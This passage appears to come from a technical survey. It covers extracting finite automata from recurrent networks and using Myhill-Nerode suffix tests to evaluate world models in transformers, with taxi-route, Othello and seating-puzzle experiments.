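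With 300 sampled strings, the method recovered the right automaton for the first six of Tomita's seven languages. For the seventh, it succeeded in three of five runs and averaged 99.6% agreement with the network, while a method that only clustered the vectors did little better than chance. The results depended heavily on the similarity threshold for merging states. For repetitions of $ab$, merging at a cosine above 0.5 produced an automaton that accepted only the empty string. At 0.99, the automaton was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation then removed. A strict threshold is safer because minimisation can remove duplicate states but cannot separate wrongly merged ones.

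Merrill and Tsilivis also found signs of merging during training. Their networks reached perfect accuracy within one or two passes through the data. For the first six languages, though, the number of extracted states before minimisation tended to keep falling for about 20 more passes, with some sharp rises. They call this implicit merging. It is consistent with van Rossem and Saxe's account, in which most merging happens after the network fits its data.

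*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extended the method to inputs that are real numbers instead of symbols. The extracted automata gave the same results as the networks on every string tested, both for Tomita's languages and for versions with real-number inputs. Slimi and colleagues warn that an extracted automaton may still accept strings that the network rejects, and may reject strings that the network accepts if it was learned from too few examples.

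### Fewer groups than the task needs

A network with redundant states has several vectors for one class. Michalenko and colleagues found what looks like the opposite when they decoded hidden vectors into states of the minimal automaton. For about 500 randomly generated languages, with minimal automata of up to 14 states, decoding accuracy was generally not very high and was lower for larger automata. Non-linear decoders did no better than linear ones.

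They formed superstates by repeatedly merging the two automaton states whose merger most improved accuracy. Decoding worked well after only a few mergers. In one six-state example, the network had combined two states that both matched runs of the digits 4 to 6 into one group.

No two states of a minimal automaton are equivalent, so some suffix distinguishes those two. A network that represented both with the same vector would be wrong after that suffix for at least one of them. The network may make such mistakes on rare strings, or it may keep the two states apart by a small difference that the decoders do not detect and that becomes visible only after later symbols. Decoding accuracy cannot show which explanation is right, but running the network on the distinguishing suffix from both states would, at least for the states tested.

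### Grouping states by what they do

The extraction program CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor) relies less on distance. It starts with all vectors in one group, then splits any group whose members give different outputs or move to different groups on the same symbol. It also merges groups that appear equivalent, and stops when the machine is deterministic. This resembles partition refinement, except that the program uses a finite set of recorded runs instead of a complete transition table.

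In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a version of it to a network that predicted the next word in a small artificial language with 30 words. The network had 1,000 recurrent units with fixed random weights, and training changed only the later layers. Training therefore could not have merged any vectors in the recurrent layer, but the program could still group them by how the trained layers responded to them.

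The recorded runs came from 200 sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". The first useful machine had five states and distinguished only the kind of word the network predicted. After "boys that", it could predict a singular verb, a mistake the network did not make. The next machine had seven states and separated singular from plural opening nouns.

Because the data are incomplete, some states have no recorded move for some symbols. The program therefore treats two states as equivalent if nothing in the data distinguishes them, a relation that Jacobsson and colleagues call "not decisively inequivalent". This relation is not transitive, because a state with no recorded moves can match two states that are known to differ. Jacobsson and colleagues merged all three, which worked in their experiments, but they point out that it can fail. Grouping states by function avoids the problem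 with distances, but it cannot supply the missing suffixes.

### What short training strings can guarantee

Van Rossem and Saxe argue that if the training data contain all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton, the learned automaton must match the task on every string. The argument works for parity. Suppose the extracted automaton is accurate and every arrow in it appears in the training data. Then each state's output is the correct parity for all training strings that lead there, and each arrow changes the parity exactly when it should. The relation "has the same output" is therefore a bisimulation between the learned automaton and the two-state one.

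This depends on the fact that the present output identifies the state of the parity automaton. Other tasks need longer strings. Suppose the task is to accept strings whose length leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Its automaton has three states. Another automaton with three states accepts strings of positive even length. The two agree on all strings of up to three symbols:

| Length of string | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
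|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder is 2 | reject | reject | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| Positive and even | reject | reject | accept | reject | accept | reject |

The wrong automaton merges strings of length 3 with strings of length 1. One more symbol would show that this is a mistake, but if the training strings stop at length 3, the only suffix that both kinds of string share in the data is the empty one. Both are rejected with no further input, so their correct outputs agree after every shared suffix in the data, as required. Near the maximum length, this requirement is much weaker than equivalence for the task.

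To rule out such mistakes, the data must also include suffixes that distinguish the task's states after each arrow. If the task has $n$ classes and the learned automaton has $c$, all strings of up to $n+c-2$ symbols are enough, by the earlier bound for two automata. This maximum length is 4 in this example and 12 for a task with seven states, even if the network has no extra classes. However, $c$ is known only after training, and only if the extraction is accurate.

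Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) give larger examples in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. They train small recurrent networks as controllers that read a grid cell, write a symbol and move, much like the control unit of a Turing machine. The training data include what an expert program reads and does at each step, but not its internal states. For binary addition, they constructed a wrong controller with 14 states that matches the 11-state expert on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. A wrong controller for multiplication has 38 states, and the expert has 32.

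Some of the trained networks were large enough to represent these wrong solutions. Yet in five out of six training configurations for each task, they passed every test, up to the maximum of 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication. Gradient descent seems biased toward the general rule here, although the wrong solutions also fit the data.

### From the extracted machine to the network

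A proof that an extracted automaton is correct for all inputs does not show that the network behaves like the automaton. Papazov and colleagues treat correctness and agreement with the network as separate questions. Their extraction program links hidden vectors that lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other. This relation is not transitive, so the program merges each connected chain of vectors into one state. If a state leads to several others on the same symbol, the program merges those too. If a merge would combine different actions, the program halves $\epsilon$ and starts again.

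The result reproduces every recorded run. Minimisation then merges two states only if they have recorded moves for the same symbols and those moves match, so missing data cannot make states look equivalent. This caution makes the machines larger. The one for binary addition has 22 states, twice as many as the expert machine.

Papazov and colleagues prove that eight extracted machines agree exactly with the expert on all valid inputs. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers checked them, and a program verified the finite lists of transitions. Each proof pairs states of the machine with stages of the expert's calculation and shows that the two members of a pair give the same action and lead to another matching pair. This pairing is a bisimulation restricted to situations that can occur on the grid.

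Extending a proof to the network requires another assumption. For machines extracted by distance, the assumption is that no further valid run would change the extracted graph. Any valid run of the network could then be added to the sample without changing the graph, so the graph must already reproduce that run. Nearly all the difficulty is in justifying the assumption. In the experiments, the graph for binary addition stopped changing by the fourth of 100 sampled runs, but the graph for decimal multiplication was still changing shortly before the 1,870th of 2,000. A long stretch without changes is the same kind of evidence as agreement on random suffixes.

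Another version of the controller allows a more specific condition. Its hidden vector is a list of probabilities, one for each state, and further training pushes the transition probabilities towards 0 or 1. Reading off the most likely transition gives the automaton. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total difference, over all inputs and times, between the hidden vector and the vector that puts probability 1 on the automaton's current state. Let $\mu$ be the smallest lead that the correct action has over any alternative when there is no such difference, and $\rho$ the largest rounding error in a score. The hidden vector can reduce the lead by at most $\varepsilon$ and rounding by at most $2\rho$, so the network and the automaton always choose the same action if

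$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho.$$

Nearly certain transitions are not enough to prove a bound on $\varepsilon$ for runs of any length. In the arithmetic controllers, the most likely transition always had a probability within $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ of 1. In the worst case, each step adds twice that amount to the difference, which could reach 1 after about four million steps. Adding two binary numbers of 5,000 ones each takes 50 million steps. The errors may not build up like this, because probability assigned to the wrong state returns to the right one when both states lead to the same next state. A proof for the network would have to show that this happens often enough on every valid input.

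## Suffix tests of world models in language models

Extracting a whole automaton from a large transformer is rarely practical, but if we already know the automaton behind a task, we can look for distinguishing suffixes directly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the Myhill-Nerode relation in this way to test whether a transformer that learns to predict the next token also learns a world model, meaning the states and rules of the domain its training sequences come from.

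The domain in their setting is a DFA in which every state accepts except one, which invalid sequences enter and never leave. For example, a list of taxi directions is valid until the taxi turns into a street that does not exist. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above a threshold $\epsilon$. The output map therefore gives the set of tokens whose probability exceeds $\epsilon$, which is a form of rounding with one sharp boundary.

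### Why next-token accuracy misleads

Vafa and colleagues say that a model recovers the world if it accepts exactly the valid continuations after every valid prefix. They prove that this holds exactly when the model accepts the right set of next tokens after every valid prefix. Earlier tests measured how often the model's top prediction was legal. Getting every set of next tokens right would prove that the model recovers the world, but a model that has learned no states at all can get a nearly perfect score.

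Their example is Cumulative Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns with $n$ rows until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column still has room. With 1,000 rows, no column is full in $(1000/1001)^7$, or 99.3%, of states, so every move is legal in those states. A model that ignores the board and always gives each column probability 1/7 therefore scores above 99%.

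Two boards can also share a huge number of continuations and still be different states. Any sequence of 999 moves is legal both from the empty board and from a board with a single disc in column 1, so the two boards share $7^{999}$ continuations of that length. But a sequence of 1,000 moves in column 1 is legal only from the empty board.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two boards that have the same legal next moves and a shortest distinguishing sequence of four moves. They report about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ shared continuations of length 29. That figure must be a mistake, because seven columns allow at most $7^{29}$ sequences of 29 moves, about $3.2 \times 10^{24}$. The argument does not depend on the exact number.

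### The interior and the boundary

Let $L(q)$ be the set of non-empty valid continuations from a world state $q$. The Myhill-Nerode interior of two states is the set of continuations they share:

$$I(q_1,q_2) = L(q_1) \cap L(q_2).$$

The Myhill-Nerode boundary $B(q_1,q_2)$ contains the suffixes that are valid from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$ and whose proper prefixes are all in the interior.

In a version of the game with two columns and two rows, the interior and boundary are small enough to list. Let $q_1$ be the empty board and $q_2$ the board with one disc in column 1. The interior is {1, 2, 12, 21, 22, 122, 212, 221}. The boundary is {11, 121, 211, 1221, 2121, 2211}, where each sequence ends with a second move in column 1, which only the empty board has room for. Swapping the two states makes the boundary empty, because any continuation that fits on the fuller board also fits on the empty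 one.

The model has a boundary of its own. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be prefixes that lead to $q_1$ and $q_2$, let $L_m(s)$ be the set of continuations that the model accepts after $s$, and define $B_m(s_1,s_2)$ from these sets in the same way. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B(q_1,q_2) \cap (L_m(s_1) \setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|B(q_1,q_2)|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m(s_1,s_2) \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))|}{|B_m(s_1,s_2)|}.$$

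Recall is the share of true distinguishing suffixes that the model also treats as distinguishing. Precision is the share of the model's distinguishing suffixes that are correct. Suppose a model distinguishes the two small boards by the suffixes 11, 121 and 211, misses the three longer suffixes, and wrongly treats 222 as distinguishing, although it is invalid from both boards. Its recall is 3/6 and its precision is 3/4.

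Vafa and colleagues compute both numbers for pairs of different states and call them distinction precision and distinction recall. For compression precision, they choose two different prefixes that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so every suffix in the model's boundary is an error. A pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

The test needs both kinds of pair. The model that always gives each column probability 1/7 accepts everything, so its compression score is perfect, but its distinction recall is 0. A model that stored every prefix as a separate state could distinguish all the boards it should and still fail on compression.

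A compression failure always involves a wrong next token. Both prefixes lead to the same world state, so after any shared suffix a token is legal in both cases or in neither. If the model accepts the token in only one case, it is wrong in one of them. The compression test therefore also finds next-token errors, but further along the sequence.

### What the sampling establishes

Running a transformer on every continuation is impossible, so Vafa and colleagues sample 30 complete continuations from the model after $s_1$, using only tokens above the threshold. The pair fails if any token in these continuations does not also exceed the threshold after $s_2$.

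A failure is conclusive because it yields a suffix after which the thresholded outputs differ. A pass is much weaker evidence, since by the earlier sampling bound, 30 agreements imply with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% of such continuations distinguish the two prefixes. The compression scores are therefore upper bounds, and more samples can only lower them. For the true boundary between different states of the street map, the researchers try every suffix of up to five symbols. They report similar results with longer suffixes.

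Random continuations can also miss rare errors. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) instead chooses valid chess sequences adversarially, to try to make a model produce an illegal next move. This tests soundness: a model is sound if it generates only valid sequences, even if it cannot generate all of them. Soundness is weaker than recovery, but the paper argues from theoretical results that it is the most we can hope for from training on samples.

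### Taxi rides in Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues matched the pickup and drop-off points of taxi rides from 2014 to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. A world state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

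The researchers generated three datasets of routes. The first contains the shortest path for each ride (2.9 million sequences). The second contains shortest paths computed after adding random traffic delays (31 million). The third contains random walks through the streets, generated without using the rides (91 million). They trained transformers with GPT-2's architecture from scratch, using 89.3 million parameters for the first dataset and 1.5 billion for the other two. The acceptance threshold was 0.01.

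The table compares the new metrics with two older tests. The next-token test measures how often the top prediction is legal. The state probe is a linear classifier that predicts the current intersection from the last layer's vector.

| Training routes | Next-token test | State probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
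| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model scores almost perfectly on four of the five measures, but half the time it accepts different continuations after two routes to the same state. This failure depends on suffix length, since the model's compression precision was 100% with one-token suffixes.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not fit on the real ones. The random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they took correct routes and mislabelled random turns at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were probably not just random errors.

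The researchers tested detours by replacing the model's turn at each step, with some probability, with another legal turn. When they replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn the model ranked lowest, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. With three quarters of its turns replaced, the random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time when the replacements were the lowest-ranked legal turns, and 74% of the time when they were random legal turns.

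### Othello and seating puzzles

The same contrast between kinds of training data appeared in the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one transformer on championship games and another on synthetic games, and the two scored about equally on the older tests. Vafa and colleagues found that the championship model had a compression precision of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, compared with 0.98 and 1.00 for the synthetic model. When they replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed 5% of games without an illegal move, and the synthetic model completed 97%.

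Varied data may help because the same state occurs with many more continuations. That would fit van Rossem and Saxe's account of recurrent networks, in which representations merge more easily when they share more suffixes, but nobody has shown that this mechanism operates in these transformers.

The researchers tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements consistent with the statements so far. They prompted each model with two sets of statements that allow the same arrangements, then checked whether it gave the same verdict on up to five further statements after both sets. The scores are historical because the models date from 2024 or earlier.

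| Model | Accuracy on solvable puzzles | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

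The paper's text says that no model exceeded 40% on compression, which conflicts with the 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B).

GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but passed only about a fifth of the compression tests. A single disagreement fails a pair, so even a modest error rate produces a low score. If a model misjudged each statement independently with probability 0.1, its two verdicts on a statement would agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and all five pairs of verdicts would agree only 37% of the time. An error rate of about 16% would produce GPT-4's score. The low score could therefore reflect either a wrong set of states or ordinary unreliability, and the puzzle tests had no control like the mislabelled taxi routes.

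### The acceptance threshold

The compression score also depends heavily on $\epsilon$. For the random-walk taxi model, a smaller set of samples gave these results:

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, the model accepts so many tokens that it resembles the Connect-4 model that accepts everything. At the highest threshold, many pairs fail the test. Some of these failures may be trivial, because a threshold can fall between two nearly equal probabilities, just as the edge of a bin can.

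Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes the model coherent, and they reached the same conclusion using acceptance rules based on the top-ranked tokens. No row of the table is perfect, which supports their conclusion. But the model looks much better at a threshold of 0.0001 than at 0.01, and the Myhill-Nerode relation provides no basis for choosing between the two.

### Later runs of the taxi test

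The original failure was partly due to short training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance had not levelled off after one. An ordinary transformer then reached a compression score of 0.65. When random detours replaced 75% of turns, 85% of its routes were valid.

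Teoh and colleagues also changed the training objective. Their method, NextLat, trains a small extra network to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the incoming token. A final-layer vector is not normally a complete internal state, because later outputs also depend on the cache. They prove that if the transformer predicts tokens perfectly and the extra network predicts the vectors perfectly, each vector contains all the information about the past needed to predict the future. The theorem does not guarantee that equivalent prefixes produce the same vector, so the state is sufficient but may not be minimal.

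| Training objective | Compression | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several next tokens, predicted separately | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several next tokens, predicted jointly | 0.32 | 87% |
| NextLat | 0.71 | 95% |

NextLat had the best compression score. Predicting several tokens separately left the compression score almost unchanged but cut failures under detours by two thirds, while predicting them jointly halved the compression score without increasing those failures. Vafa and colleagues had cited the match between their metrics and robustness to detours across their datasets as support for the metrics, but that match does not hold across these objectives.

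On the shortest-path data, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that multi-token prediction improved compression precision and that an additional training method improved it further. Its detour test replaced only 1% of turns.

### A good map and bad directions

The most serious challenge to interpreting a failed test comes from *World Modeling in Transformers*, in which Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good street map inside the original random-walk model. They could read the current intersection from the vectors at layer 18 with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. A probe also recovered the next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections it had not seen in training.

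The 2024 paper had already reported a successful probe, but a probe can find information that the network does not use. To test whether the model used it, Beckmann and colleagues edited the vectors. They replaced the direction for the taxi's real intersection with the direction for another intersection next to the destination, then checked whether the model chose the turn that leads from the substituted intersection to the destination. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, the model chose that turn in more than half of the cases.

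They trace the illegal turns to overlap between these directions. The model represents about 4,500 intersections in a small part of its vector space, with 90% of the variance in 244 dimensions. When the signal for the true intersection weakens, an overlapping one can dominate and promote turns that are illegal at the taxi's real position. This happens mostly late in a ride when the destination is still far away, a situation that almost never occurs in training.

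Intersections with the same legal next moves tend to be represented by similar directions, so many mix-ups don't immediately lead to an illegal move. During training, a smaller model seemed to group intersections by their legal moves before it told apart the members of each group. Moore's partition refinement algorithm also groups states by their present outputs first and splits the groups later, although gradient descent has no such procedure built in.

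Beckmann and colleagues then examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection. When they moved the destination further away and kept the routes fixed, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the decoded intersections were still almost always correct. They conclude that the test mainly measures how hard the whole ride is, rather than disagreement about where the taxi is when the suffix begins.

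Longer continuations give any kind of error more chances to appear, so the fall alone does not identify the cause. The researchers got better evidence by strengthening the correct position signal after every move, which raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691. This removed about a third of the failures. The rest have other causes or remain because the repair was imperfect.

The failing pairs are still not equivalent. A suffix that leads to different accepted tokens distinguishes two internal states, even if a decoder reads the same intersection from one layer of both. The decoded intersection is only part of the state, and the model also uses vectors from earlier positions, which differ between the two routes. But the new evidence undermines the inference from "these states behave differently" to "the model has no coherent map". A suffix test compares outputs, so it cannot show where in the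 network a difference arises.

The other major restriction is that the tests require a known automaton. Vafa and colleagues name this as their main limitation. This is not a problem for street maps and board games, whose states are known, but nobody can list the states of the world that ordinary text describes.

### Equivalence for a chosen computation

One way around this is to ask for less than equivalence under every suffix. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, define equivalence relative to a chosen set of contexts $\Gamma$ and a chosen computation $f$, such as assigning a label. For a model with parameters $\theta$, two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are equivalent if

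$$\rho_f\big(f_\theta(x;c)\big) = \rho_f\big(f_\theta(x';c)\big) \quad \text{for every } c \in \Gamma,$$

where $\rho_f$ keeps only the part of the result that matters for $f$. If $\Gamma$ contains all suffixes and $f$ is acceptance, this is the Myhill-Nerode relation. Park and Choi call the equivalence classes computation-relative types.

As with any other restriction on suffixes, if the chosen $\Gamma$ lacks the closure property described earlier, the relation may not be a congruence, so we cannot generally build an automaton from the types.

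The hypothesis is that a language model handles many inputs of one type through a shared internal component, the lifted state. Each input activates the component to some degree, and the component adds a fixed vector, scaled by that degree, to the model's representation. If two groups of inputs share a component, changing the component for one group should also affect the other.

Park and Choi tested this prediction with the NMR-Type Dataset, which labels whole numbers up to 1,000. They first trained a model to label even numbers "positive", multiples of 3 "negative" and multiples of 5 "positive", leaving out all multiples of 4. In the second stage, they trained it to label multiples of 4 "negative" and included examples from the earlier groups as review. The groups do not overlap, so the even group consists of even numbers that are not divisible by 3, 4 or 5.

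The researchers ran the experiment on seven models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 32 training examples per stage. After the first stage, the models generally extended "positive" to the unseen multiples of 4. In the second stage they mostly learned the exception, but accuracy on the other even numbers fell and then partly recovered. Accuracy on multiples of 5 fell less, although they have the same label. Gemma 3 12B improved on them when the researchers updated all its weights. The pattern also appeared when the examples were only in the prompt and no weights changed.

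The larger drop for even numbers is consistent with a shared component, but generalisation by similarity is a simpler explanation. Multiples of 4 resemble other even numbers more than they resemble the odd multiples of 5, so any learner that generalises by similarity would spread the correction in the same way. The experiment also measures which answers change together during learning, whereas the definition of equivalence concerns one fixed model. Agreement on a single label in one prompt format also tests very few of the continuations that could follow two inputs.

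Park and Choi describe their results as behavioural evidence consistent with the hypothesis, and say that identifying the internal states requires representational and causal analysis. They add that comparing behaviour can reveal shared computation without identifying the rule that defines the group, since parity and other properties of the numbers could produce similar changes.

Their measurements of activations do not show that a component is a lifted state. During the first stage, the patterns for multiples of 4 and for other even numbers generally moved apart, though less than either moved away from the control groups. This relative closeness decreased once the second stage began. To establish a lifted state, the researchers would have to fix the group of inputs in advance, find a component that contributes to all of them, and show that altering it changes the same computation across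 the group.
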